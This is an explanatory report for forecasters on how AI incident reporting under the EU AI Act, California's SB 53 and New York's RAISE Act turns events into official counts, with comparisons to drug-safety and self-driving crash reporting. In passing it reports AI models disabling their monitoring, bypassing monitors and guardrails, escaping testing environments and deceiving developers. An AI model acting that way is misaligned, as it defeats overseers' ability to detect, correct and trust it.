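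A forecasting question must also specify whether it counts incidents or reports. The Code allows similar incidents to share a report, which lowers the number of reports, while updates and final versions raise it. The Commission published its reporting template for general-purpose models on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* criticises the template because it has no clear field for whether a report is initial, intermediate or final. Anyone who counts forms could therefore count one incident several times.

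A provider reports a serious incident in every member state where it occurred, and each state's authority notifies the Commission. Neither Article 73 nor the draft guidance provides a common reference number that would let the Commission recognise duplicate reports.

**Confirmation.** Companies must report an incident even when a causal link to their AI system is only reasonably likely, and they have an incentive to report early. A count of initial reports therefore includes false alarms. Counting only confirmed incidents would exclude these, but incidents from late 2028 may not be confirmed until well into 2029, and Article 73 doesn't require anyone to formally confirm them.

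**Other laws.** If a medical-device maker reports a death only under the device rules, the death still seems to count under the question's wording, because it is a serious incident reported in the EU. A forecaster thinking only of the AI Act would not expect this. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers of digital products have also had to report severe security incidents through a platform run by the EU's cybersecurity agency (Mondaq, *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, 2026). An attack on an AI product might appear there, in the AI Office's files, or in both.

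Most of the AI Act's rules and the Commission's enforcement powers started to apply on 2 August 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU sets timeline for AI transparency rules as deepfake scrutiny escalates*, but the high-risk duties start later. The rules for hiring, credit and policing systems apply from 2 December 2027, so reports from those systems could cover all of 2028. The rules for AI in products such as lifts and toys apply from 2 August 2028, which leaves 152 days of that year, or about 42 percent. The total number of reports should therefore rise in 2029 even if nothing else changes. A forecasting question must also specify whether it counts incidents by the date they occur or the date they are reported. If a patient dies on 27 December 2028 and the provider learns of it on 3 January, the incident belongs to 2028 and the report to 2029.

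### Three deaths in two countries

Suppose a Dutch company sells software that ranks emergency patients by urgency. In March 2028, a faulty update makes the software put some patients with blood poisoning at the bottom of the queue. Two of them die in a Belgian hospital and one in a French hospital. The company learns of all three deaths on 20 March.

The Act lists triage of emergency patients as a high-risk use. If we set medical devices aside for now and assume that Article 73 applies in full, the draft's example of a patient wrongly classified as low risk covers this case almost exactly, even though the doctors made the final decisions.

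The company has until 30 March to report the deaths. If the faulty update also broke EU law, the deadline may be 22 March, because people in two countries other than the company's own were harmed and the update could therefore be a widespread infringement. A Belgian company with the same victims would have harmed people in only one other country, which isn't enough for a widespread infringement.

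Suppose the company sends separate initial reports to the Belgian and French authorities, and a complete report to each in May. Both hospitals also notify their national authorities. In September, French investigators conclude that the patient in France would have died the same night whatever the software had done.

| What the question counts | Answer in June | Answer in October |
|---|---|---|
| Faults that led to a death | 1 | 1 |
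| Countries where the fault led to a death | 2 | 1 |
| Deaths that the fault led to | 3 | 2 |
| Initial reports from the company | 2 | 2 |
| All reports from the company | 4 | 4 |
| All reports from the company and notices from the hospitals | 6 | 6 |
| Notices from national authorities to the Commission | 2 | 2 |

Each row is a fair reading of "serious incidents reported". The definition can support a count of one or three. It refers to "an incident or malfunctioning" that leads to a death, which suggests one malfunction with three results. But the software misjudged each patient separately, and the draft lists misclassifications among its examples of incidents.

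If the software counts as a medical device, as software that guides treatment often does in the EU, the company does not have to report the deaths under Article 73. Its reports then fall from four to zero, even though the fault caused the same number of deaths. For a forecaster, this classification matters more than all the other choices in the example.

If the triage software runs on a general-purpose model with systemic risk, and the model contributed to the errors, the model's developer must also report to the AI Office. Suppose the developer files an initial report on 30 March and resolves the incident on 30 June. Under the Code it would send updates by 27 April, 25 May and 22 June and a final report by 29 August, making five more documents in all about the same three patients.

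### Why reports are harder to forecast than faults

The multiplication by country does more than inflate the total. It also makes the total less predictable, because a few widely sold products can dominate it. Some invented numbers show how much. Suppose that providers discover an average of 20 faults a year that cause serious incidents, that nine in ten of these affect one country, and that the tenth affects all 27 members of the EU. If each fault produces one initial report per affected country, the expected number of reports is

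20 × (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 27) = 72

If faults occur independently and at a steady rate, the standard deviation of the number of faults is √20, or about 4.5, which is 22 percent of the average. The standard deviation of the number of reports is

√(20 × (0.9 × 1² + 0.1 × 27²)) ≈ 38

or 53 percent of the average. Most of that spread depends on whether one, two or four widely sold products happen to fail that year, which tells a forecaster little about how safe AI systems are in general. Real faults will fall between these extremes, and companies don't fail independently when they build on the same underlying model, which would widen the spread further.

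A forecaster who wants to measure safety should therefore count faults, for example by asking *How many distinct faults in high-risk AI systems will providers first report under Article 73 between 1 January and 31 December 2028?* The criteria would count each fault once, however many victims or countries are involved, and date it by the earliest report. They would include reports that later prove mistaken but exclude reports under Article 55 or other laws. In the triage case, the answer is one in both June and October, unless the software is a medical device.

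The weakness of this question is that somebody must read the reports and group them by fault, and the Act doesn't assign that job to anyone. The notices from national authorities to the Commission are much easier to count because they all arrive in one place, but counting them gives a fault in 27 countries 27 times the weight of a fault in one. If the Commission publishes a yearly total, a question that uses that total will be the easiest to settle. Forecasters should then find out how the Commission counts before they give a number, because in the triage case the counting method alone could change the answer from one to six.

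## What will the public see of confidential incident reports?

California should produce the first official summary of incidents under any of these American laws, in a yearly report from Cal OES due on 1 January 2027. New York's is due a year later. The public will not see the underlying incident reports, so forecasters will have to rely on the yearly reports and on whatever companies and officials choose to disclose.

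### From the developer to the state

When SB 53 took effect in January 2026, Cal OES had no official reporting system and listed only contact details on its website, according to Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead*, a guide for companies' chief lawyers. Its page on the law, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, now links to a portal where developers and members of the public can file confidentially, though the agency can ignore reports from the public.

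The 15-day deadline depends on when a developer "discovers" an incident. SB 53 doesn't define that word, and Mondaq advises companies to define it for themselves. Suppose an engineer notices strange log entries on 1 March, a manager realises on 12 March that a model has been disabling its monitoring, and the company's lawyers decide on 20 March that this is a critical safety incident. The report could be due on 16 March, 27 March or 4 April.

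New York's rule is stricter. New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) requires the developer to report an incident within 72 hours of deciding that it has occurred, or of learning enough to reasonably believe that it has. In this example the 72 hours probably start on 12 March, and the company can't delay the start by waiting for its lawyers. The report goes to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

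In both states, a developer must tell an authority within 24 hours in an emergency, but that authority could be a local police force with no role in the yearly report. The natural reading is that the developer must still file the ordinary report. But both laws make the ordinary deadline "subject to" the emergency rule, so a lawyer could argue that telling the police is enough. If that argument succeeded, some of the most dangerous incidents would be missing from the official totals.

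### What stays confidential

SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's Public Records Act, along with whistleblowers' reports and the summaries that large developers send Cal OES about the risks of using their own models internally. The California Legislature stated in SB 53 that disclosing these documents could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. New York also exempts incident reports, and the exemption still applies after the state office that receives a report shares it with another government body.

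An exemption lets an agency refuse a request for a document, but developers can still publish their own reports and officials can still comment. In August, for example, Jonathan Snow of Cal OES told legislators that OpenAI had not met the threshold. Officials can say less about incidents involving models that a company is using internally, because Cal OES must restrict those reports to staff with a specific need to know. The Hugging Face break-in happened during internal testing, so a report about it would have been restricted in this way.

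Much of what the public knows has come from news reports and litigation. Mother Jones' *Rest assured* (September 2026) relayed an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of cases in which models had bypassed monitors and guardrails. Axios's sources said that most of the results were not public and that they knew of no tangible harm. In November, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI and called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents" (CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). Neither figure is a count of critical safety incidents, so both could be accurate even if a yearly report listed none.

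### Does anyone have to publish the yearly report?

SB 53 requires Cal OES to send its anonymised yearly report to the legislature and the governor. The Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs AI transparency bill prioritizing safety* (2025) described Cal OES as "publishing" these reports from 2027, but the Act doesn't use that word for them.

The duty to publish comes from an older law on reports to the legislature, which SB 53 cites only by number. Public.Law's *Government Code section 9795* requires an agency's report to name a website where people can download it. According to a legislative digest in LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB259* (2023), state agencies already have to post such reports on their own websites. The report should therefore become public, but these rules don't guarantee that it will be on time.

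A forecaster can check whether the Cal OES report is late. California keeps a public online list of the reports that agencies must file, and each entry must show the due date and the filing date (FindLaw). The entry for Cal OES, Legislative Data Center's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, gives the due date as 1 January 2027. This helps because the wording in SB 53, "Beginning January 1, 2027, and annually thereafter", could also mean any time during 2027.

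New York's yearly report will contain more, because the office must add to the anonymised information anything else it considers relevant to the safety of frontier models and any changes to the law that it recommends. The report goes to the governor and eight legislative leaders, and the section doesn't mention posting it on a website. However, someone could request a copy, because the exemption from the state's freedom of information law covers the incident reports and risk assessments but not the yearly report.

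California's Attorney General must also produce a yearly report on whistleblowing by employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. These employees can report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53, even if no incident has occurred. Four whistleblower reports could therefore concern four incidents, one or none.

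| | California, incidents | New York, incidents | California, whistleblowers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives the individual reports | Cal OES | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Attorney General, among others |
| Usual deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from a decision or reasonable belief | None |
| Can the public request them? | No | No | No |
| First yearly report | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 | 1 January 2027 |
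| Who receives the yearly report | Legislature and governor | Governor and eight legislative leaders | Legislature and governor |
| Must it contain a number? | No | No | No |

Illinois may not publish a similar report even though its law resembles California's, so a question writer should check before naming one as a resolution source. The EU's reporting rules don't require the European Commission to publish a total of the serious incidents that national authorities pass on to it.

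### What Cal OES has disclosed so far

As of early December 2026, Cal OES did not appear to have announced how many reports it had received or what its first yearly report would look like. Its portal page covered neither in August. On 18 November, the governor's office released recommendations for tougher AI laws, which another agency had prepared in consultation with Cal OES. The announcement, Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), refers to "dozens of recent incidents" in which models escaped testing environments but doesn't give the number of reports under SB 53.

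These recommendations would require developers to report more kinds of incident, and to report them within 48 hours instead of 15 days (CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*). Eight days earlier, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, had published *Trust but Verify*, a long study of how to implement SB 53 (Ziosi, 2026). The study treats the sorting of incident information as one of the early choices that will shape California's approach for years, and it urges the state to make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. One of the study's contributors now works at Cal OES.

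Both proposals mainly concern what officials learn. If California adopted them, Cal OES would know more and the totals would probably rise, but a forecaster might still see only one anonymized number a year.

### What the totals can settle

The yearly report covers incidents that Cal OES has "reviewed" since the last one, whenever they happened. If a developer discovers an incident on 20 December 2027, it has until 4 January 2028 to tell Cal OES. That is three days after the January 2028 report is due, so the incident will probably first appear in the January 2029 report. New York's deadline for reporting the same incident is 23 December, so its first yearly report, due nine days later, might include the incident if the office processes it in time. A question about incidents in 2027 could therefore resolve differently depending on which state's report it uses.

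Adding the two states' totals would count some incidents twice, because a developer with users in both states would report the same incident to each, and readers could not identify the duplicates from the anonymised figures.

It is also unclear whether the incidents "reviewed" include reported events that turned out not to qualify as critical safety incidents. The Act doesn't require Cal OES to separate accepted reports from rejected ones, or to list the four kinds of incident separately. Without a breakdown by kind, a chemical attack that injured 60 people and a broken wrist in a warehouse would each add one to the total.

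Cal OES must leave out of its report anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity, public safety, or national security. A bare total seems unlikely to do that, but a more detailed count might, because there are few frontier developers and their accidents make the news. If the report listed one loss of control that caused an injury, and newspapers had covered only one such accident, readers would know which company was involved. To avoid this problem, agencies that publish health statistics often replace small numbers with a phrase such as "fewer than five", and Cal OES could do the same.

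If Congress or a federal agency created an incident reporting rule, the number of incidents known to Cal OES might also fall while New York's stayed the same. SB 53 allows Cal OES to accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule, even if that rule doesn't require any report to California. New York has a similar provision, but developers who use it must send the state copies of their federal reports.

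Even an official count of zero incidents would be weak evidence that none had occurred. A California law passed in 2023 requires the state to disclose each year which "high-risk" automated systems it uses to make important decisions about people. The state reported none in 2025 and six in June 2026, including COMPAS, which the prison system had used for at least ten years to predict whether inmates would reoffend (CalMatters' *California admits using high-risk AI* (2026)). The technology department said it had checked agencies' answers more thoroughly the second time. A forecaster who predicted that the official number would rise could have been right even if the state's use of these systems had not changed.

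### Will California's first yearly report show at least one critical safety incident?

This question sounds simple, but SB 53 creates three yearly reports that are due by 1 January 2027. Cal OES writes one, the Attorney General writes the report on whistleblowers, and the Department of Technology writes one on the law's definitions. A better version is *Will the first yearly report by Cal OES under section 22757.13(g) of California's Business and Professions Code show that it reviewed at least one critical safety incident?*

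Forecasting should close on 31 December 2026, before the report is likely to appear. The platform should then wait until 31 December 2027 for an answer, because the second report is due the next day and after that people might disagree about which report was the first. The criteria should cover each of the likely outcomes:

| What happens | Resolution | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The report gives a number of incidents, one or more | Yes | |
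| The report gives the number as zero | No | |
| "Fewer than five" | Yes if the report rules out zero, for example by printing zeros elsewhere; otherwise annulled | The phrase alone could include zero |
| No number, but the report describes an incident that Cal OES accepted | Yes | One example is enough |
| No number and no indication either way | Annulled | Nobody can tell |
| Only a number of reports received | Annulled, unless the text makes clear whether any qualified | Members of the public can file reports, and may be mistaken |
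| The report is late, but public by 31 December 2027 | Settled on its contents | Lateness has no bearing on the number |
| Cal OES files the report but doesn't make it public by then | Annulled, unless Cal OES or the legislature supplies a copy | The contents remain unknown |
| Cal OES doesn't produce a report by then | Annulled | There is nothing to apply the criteria to |

It would be simpler to resolve the question No whenever the public can't see an incident in the report. That rule would never lead to an annulment, but it would mix up two different things, as some invented numbers show. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 30 percent chance that Cal OES reviewed at least one incident, an 80 percent chance that the report is public in time, and a 75 percent chance that a public report makes the answer clear. If silence means No, the forecaster should give

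0.30 × 0.80 × 0.75 = 18 percent

even though the chance of an incident is 30 percent. If silence means annulment, only the clear cases count. A clear Yes still has an 18 percent chance, and a clear No has a chance of 0.70 × 0.80 × 0.75 = 42 percent. The forecaster should then give 18 / (18 + 42), which is 30 percent. The cost is that the question ends in annulment 40 percent of the time.

The annulment rule works only if Cal OES is equally likely to be clear whether or not there were incidents. An official with no incidents can safely report zero, while one with an embarrassing case may prefer to be vague. If the chance of clarity is 95 percent with no incidents but 50 percent with at least one, the annulment rule gives about 18 percent and the simpler rule gives 12. Annulment is still the better rule, but forecasters should lower their estimates because Cal OES may be less clear when there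 were incidents.

On the public evidence, No looks more likely than Yes. Snow's remark suggests that Cal OES did not count OpenAI's break-in, the best-known candidate. In September, Newsom asked state agencies how to widen the reporting duty to include "a range of loss-of-control incidents" such as the recent hackings (CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026)), which implies that the state didn't think the existing duty covered them. The main reason for doubt is that a company under this much scrutiny might have filed a report just to be safe. If Cal OES counts such reports without deciding whether they qualify, a single one could be enough for a Yes.

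## How many incidents do mandatory reporting systems miss?

California has not yet published a count of critical safety incidents, so nobody knows how many its system misses, but older reporting systems give some idea. Systems for reporting harmful drug reactions usually miss more than nine in ten, and the American system for automated cars records crashes much more completely for some carmakers than for others.

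### From events to a published number

An incident reaches an official total only after several steps. Someone at the company has to detect it, recognise that it meets the legal test and file a report, and then the agency has to include it in what it publishes:

published count = events × share detected × share recognised × share filed × share published

Each share applies to the incidents that survived the step before. The numbers below are invented.

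| Year | Events | Detected | Recognised | Filed | Published | Count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 40 | 25% | 50% | 80% | 100% | 4 |
| 2029 | 30 | 50% | 50% | 80% | 100% | 6 |
| 2030 | 50 | 50% | 20% | 80% | 100% | 4 |

Fewer events occur in 2029 than in 2028, but developers have installed better monitoring, so the reported count rises by half. In 2030 events rise by two-thirds, but company lawyers have settled on a narrower reading of the law, so the reported count falls. A forecaster who saw only the last column would get the direction of change wrong in both years.

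Detection can improve suddenly. If the three cases that Anthropic found in its old logs had been reportable, the count of reported incidents would have risen that summer because the company searched those logs.

A count of zero is also hard to interpret. In the 2028 row, each event has a 10 percent chance of reaching the published total, so if ten events happen, there is a 35 percent chance (0.9^10) that none of them appears. It would take 29 events to make it 95 percent likely that at least one appears. If each event had a 90 percent chance, two would be enough.

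This calculation assumes that the system misses incidents independently. If one developer's monitoring is broken, the system may miss all of that developer's incidents, which makes a count of zero reports even less informative.

The share of incidents missed will also differ between SB 53's four kinds of incident. The public will notice a chemical attack that injures 60 people, but investigators may take months to learn that the attacker used a frontier model. If a robot injures a worker in a customer's warehouse, the model's developer may never hear about it. A model deceiving its developer is probably the hardest kind to detect, because the deception undermines the monitoring meant to reveal it and there may be no victim to complain.

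### What researchers have measured

To measure how many incidents a reporting system misses, researchers need a more complete count of the same events. Many examples come from drug safety, where doctors and others report suspected reactions to a national agency, and researchers compare those reports with the reactions found by closer monitoring in hospitals or general practices.

The best-known review of such studies is Hazell and Shakir (2006). According to a summary in *Optimizing classification of diseases through language model analysis of symptoms*, it covered 37 studies from 12 countries, which gave 43 estimates of the share of reactions that went unreported. The median estimate was 94 percent, and the middle half ranged from 82 to 98 percent.

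At the median under-reporting rate, each report represents about 17 reactions. If 82 percent of reactions go unreported, each report represents fewer than 6, and if 98 percent do, it represents 50. So a forecaster can't correct a count by multiplying it by a standard factor, even in a field that has studied the problem for decades.

Even serious reactions often go unreported. For particular serious reactions to particular drugs, the median share missed was still 85 percent. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* describes a Canadian study of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening reaction in which the skin comes away. Canada had 674 cases over six years, and the national monitoring programme received reports of only 4 percent of them. In a study at a single Australian centre, however, 72 percent of 81 patients with severe skin reactions had a report on file. The two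 studies differ in scale and period, but reporting seems to depend a lot on where the patient is treated.

Better reporting can also make incident counts rise sharply. In Ghana, reports of adverse drug reactions rose from 13 per million people in 2012 to 126 per million in 2018, according to *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Buabeng, Dsane-Aidoo and colleagues, 2023). Better reporting probably explains much of this increase, since medicines there are unlikely to have become ten times as dangerous in six years.

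Other increases are harder to explain. In the United States, reports of serious drug reactions rose 2.6-fold between 1998 and 2005, four times as fast as outpatient prescriptions (*Why are there deadly drugs?*). The count alone can't show how much of that rise, if any, came from riskier drugs, sicker patients or more diligent reporting.

Sometimes incidents go unreported simply because people don't know how to report them. Hailu and Mohammed (2020), in *Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting in Ethiopia*, reviewed 13 studies and found that about a third of health professionals did not know how to file a report.

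The 94 percent figure is not an estimate for AI. Drug reporting relies on many busy doctors, who often have no legal duty to report, whereas there are few frontier AI developers and they have lawyers. But doctors usually report reactions to someone else's product, while AI developers report on their own, as drug companies do. *Why are there deadly drugs?* refers to documented cases in which drug companies disguised the nature of the reactions they reported.

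### Crashes of automated cars

The closest existing parallel to the AI laws is an order that the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) first issued in 2021. It requires about a hundred named companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving systems, such as those in robotaxis, or "Level 2" driver assistance, which steers and controls speed while a human driver stays attentive.

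NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) leaves the company much less to judge than SB 53 does. A crash is reportable if the driving automation system was on at any time between 30 seconds before the crash and the end of the crash, and if the crash had one of several listed results, such as a death, a trip to hospital or an airbag deployment. The company doesn't have to decide whether the automation caused the crash. It must also report before verifying anything, because "notice" of a crash includes news stories, customer complaints and lawsuits.

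These rules deal fairly well with recognition, but not with detection. Most cars with Level 2 systems belong to private owners. Some carmakers receive crash data automatically from the car, but others may never learn of a crash unless the owner contacts them.

When NHTSA first published the data in 2022, Tesla accounted for 273 driver-assistance crashes, or 69.6 percent of the total. Streetsblog California (2022) noted that Tesla's cars send crash data automatically, while some rivals wait for customers' claims, so the comparison could be skewed.

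Suppose one carmaker learns of 90 of the 100 reportable crashes its cars have, while another learns of 45 of 300. The first looks twice as dangerous, although its cars had a third as many crashes. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns about this problem and adds that the totals are not adjusted for the number of cars or the miles they drive.

Automatic data can also fail. In August, Claims Journal (2025) reported that NHTSA was examining Tesla reports that had arrived several months or more after the crashes, when the deadline was one or five days. Tesla blamed a fault in its data collection, which it said it had fixed. In a letter to the company, *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), NHTSA lists more than 100 possibly late reports and asks about crashes that customers had told Tesla about but that Tesla may never have reported. A forecaster who used the first published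 data to settle a question about the number of crashes in a given month might have got the wrong answer.

### The report that left out the dragging

On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car braked but hit her. It stopped, then moved forward and dragged her about 20 feet.

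According to NHTSA's *Consent Order*, Cruise showed the regulator a video of the whole event on 3 October. The one-day report it filed later that day omitted the dragging, as did its ten-day report on 11 October. The first report to describe the dragging came on 3 November. NHTSA asserted that Cruise had known about it when it filed the first two reports.

Cruise agreed to pay $1.5 million. It also reviewed its earlier reports and added missing details to four of them, all about low-speed crashes without severe injuries.

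The other consequences were much more expensive. California's Department of Motor Vehicles revoked Cruise's licence, and the company suspended driverless operations nationwide and recalled all 950 of its cars (Fortune (2024)). According to SFist (2024), the state's utilities commission fined Cruise another $112,500, and the injured woman received a settlement said to be between $8 million and $12 million.

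The omission changed how serious the crash looked in the reports but not the number of crashes, because this one was added to the total on 3 October either way. Under SB 53, a similar omission could also change the count, since whether an event qualifies may depend on a single detail, such as whether a model deceived its developer.

NHTSA requires a company to update its report when it learns something materially new, but under SB 53 and the RAISE Act, a developer "may" file an amended report. New York does forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable ones made in good faith.

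### A change in what counts

A new version of NHTSA's order took effect in June 2025. According to NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), the agency wanted to cut paperwork and concentrate on the crashes that had been most useful to its investigations. Companies no longer have to report a minor crash of an automated vehicle if the damage is likely to be $1,000 or less, unless the vehicle hit something or no other vehicle was involved. Usually, only one company now has to report a crash that used to require reports from several.

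Each change is reasonable, but together they make totals from before and after June 2025 hard to compare. Suppose automated vehicles have 1,000 crashes in the last year of the old rules, and a second company also reports 100 of them, which makes 1,100 reports. The next year there are 1,500 crashes, but 30 percent are now too minor to report and nobody files duplicates. That makes 1,050 reports, about 5 percent fewer than the year before, even though crashes rose by half.

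NHTSA kept the 30-second rule partly because changing it might make trends harder to compare. It also says that under the older rules, companies sometimes classified driver assistance as automated driving, or the reverse, so some crashes are counted in the wrong category.

Even under one set of rules, a count of reports differs from a count of crashes. NHTSA expects 9,574 submissions a year, 445 of which will update earlier reports.

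Consumer Reports (2025) objected that the new version of the order does not meaningfully address under-reporting by companies. Some commenters wanted independent verification of the reports, which NHTSA rejected as slow and burdensome. The agency checks police reports, news stories and consumer complaints for crashes that companies should have reported. Outsiders can check too, since it publishes most of each report every month.

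### What the AI laws encourage

Compared with NHTSA's order, the state AI laws give the developer more discretion and smaller penalties:

| | NHTSA's crash order | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the company must judge | Whether the system was on and the crash had a listed result | Whether the event is one of four kinds of critical safety incident | Same as SB 53 |
| When the clock starts | On notice, including an unverified allegation | On discovery | On a determination, or on facts that support a reasonable belief |
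| Usual deadline | Five days, or the following month for minor crashes | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Must the company update its report? | Yes, if it learns something materially new | No, but it may | No, but it may |
| Maximum penalty | $27,874 per violation per day, up to about $139 million for a related series | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |
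| Who can be fined for not reporting | Any company named in the order | Large frontier developers | Large frontier developers |
| Can the public read individual reports? | Mostly | No | No |

A single continuing violation fined at NHTSA's daily rate would exceed California's $1 million maximum on the 36th day. Frontier developers with revenue of $500 million or less must report incidents, but they face no fine under either state law if they don't. For the smallest company that can be fined, $1 million is about 0.2 percent of annual revenue. If a company thought it had a 20 percent chance of being caught, its expected fine for a first violation would be at most $200,000.

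Few companies would decide whether to report an incident based on the fine alone. Cruise lost far more from the reaction to its crash than from the federal penalty. An AI developer might conclude from this that it is dangerous to hide an incident, or that it is dangerous to let a regulator see one. Keeping reports confidential should make companies less afraid to file them, but it also stops journalists and researchers from checking them against what they know.

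Reporting systems can also miss incidents because of when the deadline starts. Under SB 53, it starts when a company discovers an incident, so a company that doesn't look for incidents will rarely trigger it. New York's "reasonable belief" standard makes it harder for companies to ignore facts they know, but doesn't require them to look for others. The New York State Senate's text addresses this indirectly by requiring large developers to publish a framework that describes how they identify critical safety incidents. The state can fine developers for not following their frameworks, but each company writes its own.

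Employees may report incidents that their employer doesn't. If five people know about an unreported incident and each independently has a 10 percent chance of telling the authorities, the chance that at least one does is 41 percent. But SB 53's special protections mainly cover a company's safety staff. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility. An engineer on another team who notices falsified logs may not qualify. The RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, so employees in New York would have to rely on other laws.

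### Reports of incidents that don't qualify

Companies also report too much. Filing under SB 53 takes little effort, and failing to file could cost a large developer $1 million, so a cautious lawyer will often advise filing. NHTSA deliberately encourages over-reporting in its order because it wants to hear about alleged crashes while the evidence is fresh.

Over-reporting doesn't cancel out under-reporting. Suppose 40 critical safety incidents happen in a year and four reach the official total, as in the 2028 example. If companies also file eight precautionary reports about events that don't qualify, and the agency counts them all, the total rises to twelve. That is still far below 40, and two-thirds of the events counted aren't critical safety incidents.

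Both kinds of reporting are likely to increase after a scandal, because companies search their logs more carefully and lawyers become more nervous. A jump in reported incidents in the year after the Hugging Face break-in would therefore be weak evidence that AI had become more dangerous.

### Could anyone measure the gap for AI?

The EU might be able to, because both providers and deployers have to report serious incidents. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, releasing them and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. The same method works with two lists of incidents:

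estimated total = (incidents on list A × incidents on list B) / incidents on both lists

If providers report 30 incidents, deployers report 20, and 10 appear on both lists, the estimated total is 30 × 20 / 10 = 60. The authorities know of 40, so about 20 went unreported.

The method assumes that being on one list doesn't make an incident more likely to be on the other. Under the AI Act that is false, since a deployer must tell the provider about any serious incident it finds. This makes the overlap too large and the estimated total too low, so the formula probably understates how many incidents go unreported. Someone would also have to identify which reports on the two lists describe the same incident.

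California has no second list of incidents to compare with its mandatory reports. Researchers could compile one from news stories and lawsuits, but they couldn't match it with the reports, which are confidential.

### Reports filed and events that occurred

The number of reports filed depends mostly on how many companies are covered, how they monitor for incidents, and what the rules require them to report. A forecaster should start from the previous count, if there is one, and ask whether any of these has changed. The question's criteria should specify which version of the rules applies, whether updates and duplicates count, and the cutoff date for late reports. An official total can then settle the question even if it misses most incidents.

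For a question about whether an event occurred, the same total is only one piece of evidence. A well-documented report can justify Yes, whoever published it, but a total of one with no explanation might reflect a precautionary filing. A total of zero should not settle the question as No unless the event would be very hard to miss. People would almost certainly notice a disaster with hundreds of deaths, although AI's part in it could stay hidden. Deception inside a company's test environment would be much easier to miss.

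Forecasters should also avoid estimating the true number of incidents from the number reported. If California reported four genuine incidents and its system missed a share within the range found by the middle half of the drug studies, the true number would be anywhere from 22 to 200. Until somebody measures what share of AI incidents go unreported, forecasters who want to know about events should ask about events rather than reports, and accept that the answer may depend on journalists, investigators and courts.

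## Can investigations, lawsuits and court findings settle a question?

Investigators and courts can uncover facts missing from a company's own reports, because they can demand documents and question witnesses under oath. But most legal steps don't decide whether AI caused any harm, and the few that do can come many years after the event.

### What each legal step establishes

An official may open an inquiry because of strong evidence or only in response to headlines, so its opening shows little about what happened. The same is true of a subpoena, a legal order to produce documents or testify.

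A complaint starts a civil lawsuit and gives one side's account. When California sued OpenAI in November 2026, its lawyers described their factual claims as "based on information and belief" in the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. This means they believe the claims but don't claim to know them firsthand.

The defendant then usually asks the judge to dismiss the case. At this stage an American judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual claims are true and asks only whether they would amount to a legal wrong. Those claims are therefore still untested if the judge lets the case proceed.

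Most cases that survive this stage settle. The defendant typically pays, admits nothing and keeps the terms private. The nearest equivalent in a criminal case is a guilty plea, which does include an admission, but often to a lesser offence than the original charge.

A jury's verdict consists of its answers to written questions, so it contains a finding about AI only if one of those questions was about AI. Appeal judges mostly review the trial for legal errors rather than re-deciding the facts. They can overturn a verdict because the trial judge instructed the jury incorrectly, without anyone deciding that the AI was harmless.

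Regulators can impose penalties without a trial, but the penalties are often for something other than the harm. Cruise paid its $1.5 million federal penalty for omitting from its reports that its car had dragged a pedestrian.

| Step | What it establishes | Does it contain a finding that AI caused harm? |
|---|---|---|
| Inquiry opened | An official wants answers | No |
| Complaint filed | One side alleges something | No |
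| Ruling that the case may proceed | The allegations would support a claim if they were true | No |
| Settlement | Both sides prefer a deal to a trial | Rarely, since most defendants admit nothing |
| Verdict | What the jury concluded on the questions it had to answer | Yes, if a question asked about it |
| Judgment after appeal | The result of the trial stands or falls | Only if the trial produced one |
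| Regulator's penalty | The regulator believes that a company broke a rule | Only if the rule concerns harm |

### Three deaths

On 18 March 2018, a self-driving car that Uber was testing killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber settled with her relatives within two weeks, and a year later a county prosecutor found no basis for charging the company.

In November 2019, the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, found that the software had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never correctly classified her as a pedestrian. Even so, the Board's "probable cause" was that the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at her phone instead of the road. The Board also listed Uber's poor safety management as a contributing factor. Federal law bars the use of the Board's conclusions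 as evidence in lawsuits for damages.

Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. On 28 July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, a lesser offence, and received three years of probation. The criminal case ended more than five years after Herzberg's death without a ruling on the software.

The crash behind *Benavides v. Tesla* happened on 25 April 2019 in Key Largo, Florida. George McGee was driving a Tesla with its driver-assistance system, Autopilot, switched on. He reached for a phone he had dropped, and the car ran through a junction and hit a parked vehicle. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injured her boyfriend.

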